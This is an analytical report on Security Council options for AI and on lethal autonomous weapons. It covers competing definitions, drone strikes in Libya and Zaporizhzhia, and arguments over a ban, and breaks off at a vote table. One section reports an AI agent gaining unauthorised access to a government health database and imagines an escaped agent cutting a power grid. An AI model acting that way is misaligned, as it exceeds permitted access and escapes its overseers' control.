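Security Council Report suggests dividing the work on cybersecurity as the UN divided its work on small arms, such as rifles and pistols. The Council first debated these weapons in 1999. In 2001 states at a UN conference agreed a programme of action on stockpiles, marking and tracing, and the Council left that work to them. It used its own powers in particular wars, through arms embargoes, expert panels that traced illegal supplies, and peacekeeping missions that helped to disarm fighters. The Council did not adopt a general resolution on small arms until 2013.

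The model would also suit AI, but with two drawbacks. States have not yet agreed a comparable programme on AI and security that the Council could apply. Fourteen years is also a long time for a technology that has changed as much as AI has since the Council first discussed it.

### An autonomous weapon crosses a border

If one state's autonomous weapon killed people in another state, the Council could take up the attack as it would any other. Two recent meetings show that the technology matters little when the Council decides whether to take something up.

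On 17 and 18 September 2024, communication devices exploded across Lebanon, killing civilians and injuring so many people that medical services struggled to cope. Lebanon alleged that cyber operations had set the devices off remotely and requested an emergency meeting. Algeria, then a Council member, pushed for the meeting, and the Council held it on 20 September under its existing item on the Middle East. Several members spoke about how malicious use of information technology can harm people. Russia, which normally wants the General Assembly to handle such matters, encouraged Lebanon to clarify what had happened by using a directory of national contact points created through an Assembly process.

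A year later, Poland asked for a meeting after reports that Russian drones had entered its airspace on the night of 9 September 2025. At an emergency briefing on 12 September, Council members discussed the danger of a wider conflict, and Russia called the allegations baseless. Poland and Lebanon did not have to show that drones or pagers in general threatened the peace, and members did not have to agree on whether the technology included AI.

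An autonomous weapon would add a difficulty, because the state that launched it might say that the weapon had malfunctioned and that nobody had ordered the attack. This matters for blame, but Article 39 does not require the Council to prove intent before it finds a threat. An investigation under Article 34 could establish whether the weapon failed. The Council would then aim any binding measures at the states involved, and a permanent member among them could veto those measures even if the facts were clear.

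### An armed group uses AI

The Council already treats terrorism as a threat to the peace, so a militant group's use of a chatbot to plan a bombing, or of AI to steer a drone into a market, would add almost nothing to the Council's authority. There is also some political common ground. China has urged the Council to prioritize tackling the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks.

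The harder question is whether all states should have new duties. At the September 2025 debate, Morocco suggested that the Council consider something similar to resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of non-state groups. The Council has a legal route to do this, but AI is harder to contain than weapons materials. A government can lock up and count its uranium or nerve agent, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has published it. The same model may also help a student with chemistry homework and a terrorist with a bomb. Ukraine's foreign minister said at the same debate that AI "has no physical borders", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. A duty to keep AI from terrorists would be nearly impossible to enforce, but states could carry out a narrower duty to criminalize the use of AI to develop a biological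 weapon.

### A company loses control of its system

The third case is the least like anything the Council was set up to handle, and events in 2026 came close to it. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government database of health statistics. Australia's prime minister disclosed this on the day of the Council's September briefing. No government is known to have ordered either intrusion. The Council can discuss such events, and it did, but they would be a weak basis for finding a threat to the peace because the harm was limited.

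States have been cautious even about deliberate cyberattacks. Security Council Report examined letters in which governments complained to the UN about them. Few governments invoked Article 39, most did not ask for a meeting, and none in the examples it cited called the incident a use of force or an armed attack. Albania, for instance, cut diplomatic ties with Iran in 2022 over what it called a "heavy cyberattack" and informed the Council by letter. A government is even less likely to invoke Article 39, or allege a use of force or an armed attack, over an accident at a foreign company.

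It would be different if an escaped agent shut down part of a country's power grid while that country was in a military crisis with the company's home state. The country's government might well mistake the outage for an attack. Singapore's foreign minister warned the Council in 2025 that an AI incident could lead to misunderstandings and escalation between states, and did not rule out a Council role in coordinating the response. This would be a dispute between two states that risked war, which is what Article 34 was written for. The Council could bring both governments into a private dialogue and press the company's home state to share what the company knew. If the danger grew, members could find a threat to the peace, whether or not anyone had intended the first failure.

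General duties to prevent such accidents are much harder to justify. The Council addresses states, so these duties would reach companies through national law. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except through enforcement measures after a finding under Article 39. Licensing for the most advanced AI, which Bengio called for in September according to Stanciuc, would normally be a domestic matter. Guatemala has suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI that improves itself, copies itself without human help or helps make weapons of mass destruction. These red lines are more specific than general duties, but the United States could veto them, and its statements suggest that it would.

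### Proposals for regular work

Two sets of proposals try to improve the Council's work without first settling this argument. Security Council Report's main proposal was the informal expert group that first met in November 2026. Its precedent was the group on protecting civilians, which the United Kingdom started in 2009 without a resolution or the agreement of every member. That group meets mainly before the Council renews a peacekeeping mission's mandate, and Security Council Report credits it with helping the Council include protection in its decisions more consistently.

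A technology group could do similar work. In February 2024, drones carrying explosives attacked UN peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Before the Council next renews that mission's mandate, for example, specialists could explain whether armed groups are likely to get drones that find targets without a pilot, and what equipment would protect the peacekeepers. Diplomats could then put specific provisions in the mandate. But attendance is voluntary, so a member that dislikes the subject can stay away and oppose the same provisions later.

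The Center on International Cooperation also wants to adapt existing arrangements. In *Aware but Unwired*, it recommends recurring briefings on AI, more use of expert bodies to monitor violations that involve technology, and a clearer account of when AI-related events amount to a threat under Article 39. It adds that the Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

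Briefings are the easiest of these to arrange. Expert monitoring would help where the Council already has a sanctions panel, as it does for some wars, but it would not cover an AI company in a country that is not under sanctions. It would also leave much of the attribution problem unsolved, because investigators may trace an attack to a particular computer and still not know who ordered it, or whether anyone did.

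The proposal on Article 39 is the most ambitious and probably the least likely to be adopted in writing. Members value their freedom to decide case by case, and a permanent member would have to accept a test that others might use against it or its companies. A more modest version could work, in which the expert group would go through hypothetical incidents in advance and ask what evidence members would want, from whom and how quickly. That would not bind anyone, but it could save days in a crisis.

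All of this depends on governments continuing to raise the subject, so Security Council Report also suggested voluntary commitments that one presidency could hand on to the next, as Ireland, Kenya and Mexico did for women, peace and security in 2021. More than 20 current and former members have endorsed the 2021 commitments, though they have carried them out unevenly. The December 2025 joint statement on AI, which Slovenia initiated and France, Denmark and Greece joined, is a possible start. The Stimson Center reported that the four undertook to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's mandate but took no position on who should govern the technology. Slovenia has since left the Council, and Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, so by January 2027 France will be the only signatory with a seat.

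## What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most governments would accept this definition, but they disagree about what it means to select a target and how much a person may decide in advance. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short guide for the US Congress, described such weapons as not yet in widespread development. A month later *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, pointed out that the United States and other countries have fielded weapons with autonomous functions for decades, including the Phalanx ship gun, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, and the Harpy, a drone that attacks radars. Under set conditions, all of these can select and attack a target without a person triggering each attack. The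 two publications disagree mainly about which weapons the term covers.

### The steps of an attack

Armed forces choose targets in stages. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, describes NATO's procedure in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Political leaders first define which kinds of target the forces may consider. Staff then locate and identify candidates, test the intelligence, check that each candidate is a lawful military objective, and rank them. Just before the attack, the crew must confirm that the person or object they are about to strike is the target on the list.

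Five steps are enough to compare weapons: finding an object, identifying it, choosing to attack it, striking it, and calling off the strike if something changes.

| Weapon | Find | Identify | Choose | Strike | Call off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Pilot searches by video | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot fires or steers the drone in | Pilot, while the link works |
| Drone that locks on to its pilot's target | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot marks the target on a screen | Software steers the drone in | Pilot, if the link still works |
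| Loitering munition (Harpy) | People pick the area and sensors search it | People load a library of radar signals and software looks for a match | Software | Software | Software, if the radar goes silent |
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode (Phalanx) | Radar | Software applies preset criteria, such as speed and course | Software | Software aims and fires | Crew, if they are quick enough |
| Drone that picks its own target | People set a route or area and a camera searches it | Software trained on images | Software | Software | Nobody, if the drone has no link |

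The second type is common in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts a pilot's video in the last moments before impact. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes this use of AI for the "last mile", after a remote pilot has selected the target. The software has to keep following that target without having to choose it.

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until there is a target to hit. Many models send video to an operator who chooses the target, so they count as remotely piloted drones. The Israeli-made Harpy can work without an operator. A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is, and it searches for radar signals, compares them with those in its library and dives at the source of a match.

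Even with the Harpy, people do part of the identifying. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, build the library of signals and set how close a match must be. But they do not check the individual object. Sari gives the example of mobile rocket launchers, which are lawful targets as a class. When a sensor detects a vehicle, it still has to be identified as a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. If software chooses the target, only the software can make that check, because nobody knew about the vehicle at launch.

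The check is also harder for some weapons than others. A weapon can identify an active radar by its signal. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a mode in which it learns what a type of target looks like and then searches for it with a camera. This mode relies on appearance, and a civilian object can look much like a military one.

### Four definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, has one of the broadest definitions. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The definition does not require AI, and the ICRC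 counts mines as a rudimentary autonomous weapon.

The US Defense Department uses a similar definition in Directive 3000.09. The department issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in 2023, and it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and could override it. A separate "semi-autonomous" class, which includes many homing missiles, covers weapons meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover mines.

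The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In general, senior officials must approve a weapon that meets the US definition before the Defense Department develops and fields it, but the department's directive exempts some defensive systems that protect ships and bases from sudden attack.

China's definition is far narrower. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, it listed five basic characteristics:

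- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2022 China called weapons with the characteristics on the 2018 list "unacceptable" and proposed a second category of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which people can control and suspend at any time. Few commanders would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that attacked regardless of target. A crew can switch off a Phalanx, and a Harpy does not teach itself new abilities, so neither fits the list. China could therefore support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons without giving up any system that militaries are known to use.

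The newest definition comes from the CCW expert group (the GGE on LAWS), which argued over almost every word. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group had dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Sari wanted it removed again because people always do some of the identifying beforehand, so a government might claim that its weapon does not identify targets by itself and is therefore not covered.

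The word "lethal" was also contested. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a disarmament organization that follows the talks, records the objection that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept the word but added that a weapon still counts if somebody uses it only to injure people or destroy objects. He was still circulating new suggestions for the definition paragraph on 31 August 2026, the first day of the group's last session, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

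The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries supported it. Before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding that a weapon counts if it can do these tasks, whatever its makers designed it for. The group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. A gun built to shoot down missiles is therefore not excluded just because it is defensive.

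He then said that a weapon counts as autonomous if people set only a category of target, such as military trucks, and the system works out which trucks to attack. It does not count if the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked the specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified.

These two rules are hard to combine because the first is about what the machine can do and the second is about what people did in a particular attack. Some drones have both a manual mode and a self-targeting mode. When a pilot chooses the target, such a drone seems to count as an autonomous weapon under the first rule but not under the second.

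None of the four definitions comes with a full list of weapons. The table applies their wording to real types.

| Weapon | ICRC | US directive | China, 2018 | CCW group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | No | No | No | No |
| Drone that locks on to its pilot's target | No | No, semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
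| Mine that a person's weight sets off | Yes, in a rudimentary form | No | No | Probably not, as it identifies nothing |
| Drone that picks its own target from a set category | Yes | Yes | Only if it has all five characteristics | Yes |

In August 2026, shortly before the expert group adopted its report by consensus, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called a draft of the group's definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. A week after the adoption, the American delegate praised the definition as a flexible and clear account of what makes these weapons different, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China also welcomed the report, but it has not necessarily given up its own narrower list, because the group's text is a working definition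 and accepting it does not commit any government to ban anything.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from a March 2021 report to the Security Council by the Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the Council's arms embargo on the country. The report describes fighting around Tripoli in 2020. Turkish-backed forces of the UN-recognised government had driven back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar.

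The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a small, four-rotor explosive drone made by the Turkish company STM. The panel added that the autonomous systems had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Two months later, news outlets reported this as possibly the first time a machine had hunted people on its own.

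The passage does not establish that. It lists several kinds of weapon joined by "or", so a reader can't tell which weapon hit which convoy. "Remotely engaged" could describe an attack by a pilot. The sentence about programming describes what the drones could do without a data link, not what any of them did. A drone that locks on to a target its pilot has chosen can also finish its attack after losing the link. The panel did not name anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target, or give the date and place of such a strike.

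STM's statements do not settle the matter either. The company had advertised the drone as capable of autonomous attacks, but after the news reports, its chief executive said that it could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his answer does not make clear whether the button launches an attack on a target the operator has seen on a screen and chosen, or starts a search in which the software chooses the target.

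Wreckage can show that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, which was enough for a panel whose job was to trace arms shipments. The panel published none of the evidence needed to show that one killed someone autonomously, namely the drone's settings for that flight and either video or a record of its radio link, all matched to a known victim.

Under the 2026 definition, the Kargu-2 would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon if its self-targeting mode worked as advertised. That classification would not establish how anyone in Libya died. Türkiye joined the consensus on the definition in September, but stated for the record that it considers the text descriptive and that nothing in it requires constant direct human control of a weapon.

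### The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, is much better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a gas station there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kramer's sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city.

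Investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Each drone carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they found images of the terrain that let the drone navigate by landmarks, and code showing which types of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

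They concluded from this that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Near the station, the software was supposed to find the exact target autonomously, most likely the propane tanks. It never reached that stage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded short of its target. So by the officials' account, the three people died because the software steered badly, not because it selected them as targets.

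The missing antennas and the radio silence make it very unlikely that someone was flying the drone by radio, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio either. The computer could have been used only for navigation, which was the purpose of the terrain images. The code is the strongest evidence that the drone was meant to choose its own target, but the public relies on officials of a country at war with Russia for that evidence. They showed reporters two other drones from the attacks, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Nvidia products. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

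Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, supports the main conclusion. She called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine had also recovered similar wreckage before the attack, and says Russia has been testing these drones in the city since May.

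People who accept the findings still disagree about what to call the drone. The local air-defence commander, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, said machines were "making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool" that had been trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

The expert group's definition doesn't settle whether the drone counts. One could argue that it doesn't, because the operators had picked a specific group of targets, the tanks at one gas station, or that it does, because they had supplied only a category, propane tanks, and a place to look. It would help to know whether they had seen the tanks in a photograph or just assumed a gas station would have some. The American definition raises the same problem, because under it a weapon that attacks only a specific group chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous.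 The ICRC's definition fits more easily, since the drone was to select the exact object using its camera and a general profile.

The drone would almost certainly not count under China's list of five characteristics. It had no radio link, so nobody could stop it after launch, which is a characteristic on the list that real weapons seldom have. But investigators have not reported that it could expand its own abilities or that it attacked regardless of the target.

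The definition also matters less to the victims' families than who chose the gas station. Local officials say Russia has been testing the drones on gas stations and military recruitment centres. Unless the station had a military use, the people who programmed the flight had already chosen an unlawful target, and a human pilot following the same orders would also have broken the law.

### Why one line does not work

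Operators could give the same drone any of four instructions: fly to these coordinates, hit the propane tank at this gas station, hit any propane tank in this district, or hit any vehicle you find in the next hour. The software might be almost identical for the last three. Most people would say that the drone is choosing its targets under the fourth instruction, and many would say so under the third. But the only necessary difference between the second and the third is how much the operators knew about the target when they launched the drone. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently had something like the second instruction, which is why experts can describe it in opposite ways.

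A drone can also start to act as an autonomous weapon in the middle of an attack. Suppose a pilot marks a truck and then loses the link to the drone. The truck drives behind a building, and the software locks on to a different truck that comes out on the far side. The drone then hits a truck the pilot didn't choose. All four definitions would exclude this drone as long as it worked properly.

Evidence is also a problem, because a strike by a self-targeting drone can look exactly like a strike by a piloted one. In Libya, investigators knew the drone's model but could not say which mode it was in. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could say more only because Russia had left the drone's computer unencrypted, which would be easy to change.

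The Council can discuss an attack without defining autonomous weapons, but a rule has to specify which weapons it covers. In its December 2025 draft, the expert group showed another way to describe these weapons. It asked states to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own. By those measures, a Phalanx that fires at incoming missiles for a few minutes on the open sea is very different from a drone that searches a city for an afternoon, although both count as autonomous. How tight the limits should be is part of the argument over [whether to ban such weapons](#).

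### Ukraine's own use of autonomy

Ukraine is testing these drones too. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as the country's defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system. According to Meduza, the tests are taking place in Russian-annexed Crimea, the software selects targets on its own, and nobody has reported any deaths from the tests.

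Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* about an attack near Bakhmut around 2024 in which ten small drones flew towards Russian positions with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The drones sent back no video, so the operators had to fly other drones over the area afterwards, and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

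UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* described his statements in August 2026 as the only evidence so far that fully autonomous weapons have killed soldiers. The evidence is thin because it comes from one person in the industry, and the later flights could show what had been hit but not how the software had picked it. If the account is accurate, though, this is a clearer case than Zaporizhzhia, because the drones were given an area to attack rather than a particular object.

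Most of the AI on Ukrainian drones does much less. So far, both sides have used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. A drone that does only this is not an autonomous weapon under any of the four definitions. Ukraine also uses AI to help interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones in the air. UNITED24 Media credits interceptors with nearly 30% of aerial kills and puts their success rate with AI assistance at up to 95%. Because their targets are unmanned, interceptors endanger few people other than those who might be hit by falling wreckage.

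Ukraine's official position is unclear. The same article reports that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Neither statement explains the tests in Crimea. The ministry may treat experiments as an exception or apply the rules only to weapons in regular service.

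## Whether to ban autonomous weapons, and the talks on rules

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets, although Russia and Ukraine are both testing them. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN committee for negotiations on such weapons. Three weeks later the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, could not agree to start negotiations. They gave their expert group two years to draft rules but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding.

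People who want a ban make four main arguments, which do not all support the same ban: machines cannot reliably apply the law of war, nobody is held responsible for their mistakes, killing by machine offends human dignity, and cheap autonomous weapons will spread and make war more likely.

### Whether machines can apply the law of war

International humanitarian law requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians, to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to call off an attack when the facts change. The argument for a ban runs as follows:

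1. These rules call for judgement about a particular situation, such as whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a shepherd or somebody trying to surrender.
2. Software cannot make such judgements reliably, above all in conditions its developers did not foresee.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks, no person makes them either.
4. Its use will therefore lead to unlawful attacks, so states should prohibit it.

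Few governments dispute the first premise. Whether the second holds depends on the weapon and where it is used. Software can match the signal of an air-defence radar far more easily than it can recognise surrender. Weighing civilian harm is harder still, because the military gain from destroying a bridge depends on the commander's plan, which no sensor can detect. The third premise is too broad. A ship's captain who knows that no civilian aircraft are nearby can make the judgement before switching on an automatic gun. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search for a long time in places where civilians live, since nobody can judge those attacks in advance.

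Russia's main objection is that existing law is enough. According to a United Nations transcript, it told a CCW preparatory meeting in September 2026 that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. This is a serious objection because the law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and more than 170 states have accepted a duty to review the legality of new weapons. If a weapon cannot make that distinction in some conditions, using it in those conditions is already illegal.

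Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law sets the required result but not how to reach it. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and decides for itself how reliable they must be. Austria warned the same meeting that this could produce many different national interpretations. The American delegate, who did not ask for a treaty, said that the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The second question matters a great deal for software, which an army may update every week. An officer in the field can hardly be expected to know what the law requires if governments need years to agree on it. But this reply is an argument for clearer rules, which could be made without a ban or even a treaty.

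### Who answers for a mistake

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the second argument in 2007. In his view, a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers of an autonomous weapon may have warned that it would sometimes fail, and the commander did not choose the target and could not predict the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

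The usual answer is that commanders remain responsible for the weapons they use. In September 2026 the CCW expert group agreed, as CCW states had in 2019, that responsibility for using these weapons cannot pass to a machine. An officer who sends a drone to hunt trucks in a crowded city, knowing that it mistakes ambulances for trucks, is as much to blame as one who fires an inaccurate rocket into the same streets. If the drone had passed good tests and the officer used it as instructed, there may be no crime if it hits an ambulance by mistake, as with some accidents involving ordinary weapons.

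Rules on criminal responsibility work less well when an autonomous weapon makes a choice its operator did not expect. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the officer who used the weapon did not intend the deaths that resulted. Commanders are also liable for crimes they failed to stop their subordinates from committing, but that rule does not help here because software cannot commit a crime. The state may still owe compensation, and the victims' families could sue it if a court would hear them, but there would be no person to prosecute.

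Good records would narrow the gap in responsibility. If investigators know what the weapon detected, what its tests had shown and who set its limits, they can judge whether the officer was reckless. The responsibility argument is therefore a strong reason to require records and a named officer responsible for each use. It is a weaker reason to ban every autonomous weapon, because such records could meet much of the objection. Brazil complained that states had removed the traceability requirement from the expert group's final report, although every earlier version had contained it.

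### Human dignity

Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, describes these weapons as "delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". Many people think this is wrong however well the machines work, so better software would not weaken this argument as it would the first two. They hold that a person is owed at least a decision by another human being before being killed, and that matching someone's shape or movements to a stored profile is not such a decision. On this view, the killing wrongs even a soldier who was a lawful target.

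The case for a ban also faces the objection that machines may make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and does not panic or take revenge. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the United States said in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Suppose that soldiers clearing a village would kill five civilians by mistake and autonomous drones would kill two. A ban would then mean three more civilian deaths, and the villagers might well prefer the drones. Soldiers also kill without considering each person, as when they shell a map square.

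One reply is that the same sensors can guide a weapon while a person approves each target, so the fair comparison is often between a machine alone and a machine with a person. But the person can approve targets only while the data link works, and jamming is the main reason armies in Ukraine want autonomy. The claim about fewer mistakes is also about what well-made weapons could do, whereas the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently could not steer around a building.

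Test results can't settle the dignity argument, and people who don't share the intuition behind it have little reason to accept it. Many people do seem to share something like it. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) cites a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. But the survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a treaty, and people who support controls may not support a ban.

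### Cheap weapons and more war

The last argument is that when many states and armed groups have these weapons, attacks become more common and rivals arm in response. The parts are cheap, including the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones, and one person can launch more drones than a team of pilots could fly. Leaders who can attack without risking their own soldiers face less resistance at home. A government may also find it hard to prove who sent a drone that carries no radio.

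The evidence for the first steps of the argument is good. It is less certain that cheap weapons lead to more wars, because remotely piloted drones already keep their crews out of danger. Autonomy mainly lets militaries use more weapons and keep attacking when an enemy jams the control link.

Critics respond that a ban would not stop autonomous weapons from spreading. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but a software update that takes minutes may be enough to turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. States that obeyed the ban would then face enemies that did not. David van Weel, then a NATO official, made this point about an attack by a drone swarm in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Countries Take Small Steps Toward Limiting Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, saying "you need AI in that case in order to be able to counter AI". Such fears led five states near Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia,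 Lithuania and Poland) to decide in 2025 to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

Van Weel's example is weaker than it looks, because a drone that rams other drones does not hunt people, and the main treaty proposals would allow it within limits. Supporters also point to the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which has 111 parties and no inspectors. States banned those lasers before anyone had used them in war, and armies have largely avoided them. But blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not, while both sides in Ukraine have strong reasons to want drones that jamming can't stop.

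A rule is easier to verify if it concerns what people do with a weapon. Nobody can inspect every drone for hidden software, but investigators in Zaporizhzhia could see that the wreckage had no antenna for receiving an operator's commands. If a rule required that crews be able to call off a weapon, the missing antenna would suggest a breach. Such evidence comes only after an attack, and it does not reassure a government that must decide today what to build.

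### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

Most governments that want a treaty support a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC's version, which many of them follow, would prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict and weapons meant to attack people directly. For all others, it proposes limits on the targets, the area, the length of the operation and the number of attacks, and a requirement that a person be able to step in.

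A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would remain legal under these rules, probably with limits on when a crew may leave it in automatic mode. A drone that attacks radars would also remain legal, even though the radar's crew might die. A drone that searches a trench for soldiers would be illegal however accurate it was. A drone that hunts trucks is harder to classify. Its target is formally an object, but a truck nearly always has a driver inside, and civilians drive trucks too. The ICRC would deal with this by limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which includes tanks and leaves out most trucks.

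Worries about the law of war support the prohibition on unpredictable weapons, and concern for dignity supports the prohibition on attacking people. Limits on how long and where a weapon can operate make it easier to hold an officer responsible, because an officer who releases a weapon for ten minutes over a known position can foresee what it may hit. The proposal does least to address the spread of cheap weapons to groups that ignore treaties.

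Guterres appealed to the Council in July 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, joined his appeal that October. They renewed it in August 2026, four months before the deadline, when negotiations had still not begun. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

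### The expert group and its working text

The CCW expert group decides everything by consensus, so in practice any one of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision. Its first notable product was a list of eleven guiding principles, which CCW states endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for using them, states should review new weapons, and developers should consider the risk of terrorists getting hold of them. Every major military power could accept the list, partly because it did not require any of them to give up a weapon.

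UNODA's *Final report* (2025) records that CCW states gave the group a new mandate in November 2023, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the building blocks of an agreement that might or might not be binding. In 2024 the chair, In den Bosch, put forward a working text that diplomats called the rolling text because he kept revising it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024 and revisions in March, May and September 2025. In January 2026 he went through his latest changes with observers, including campaign groups and states outside the treaty, according to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The group met formally for 30 days over three years.

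Besides the definition, the report adopted in September 2026 contains some useful commitments. States agreed that armed forces should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, with suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and should be able to stop them where feasible. They also agreed to guard against biased data and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

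Much was lost from the report, which Human Rights Watch (2026) called "significantly watered down". Several governments agreed. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said that the final version no longer referred to reliability and predictability, and did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba and Panama regretted the removal of ethical considerations. A treaty's prohibitions would have rested on these passages. The remaining text is mostly the second part of the two-part proposal, in language that lets each state decide what is suitable or feasible.

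Germany had also wanted more, but it called the report an excellent result given how far apart the delegations were. That view has merit, because in 2023 states had not agreed on which weapons they were discussing or how people should control them, and now they had agreed on both, including the United States, Russia and China.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can adopt a resolution even if a few states object, so supporters of a treaty have used its votes to show how few states are opposed. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a draft each autumn before the full Assembly does.

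| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
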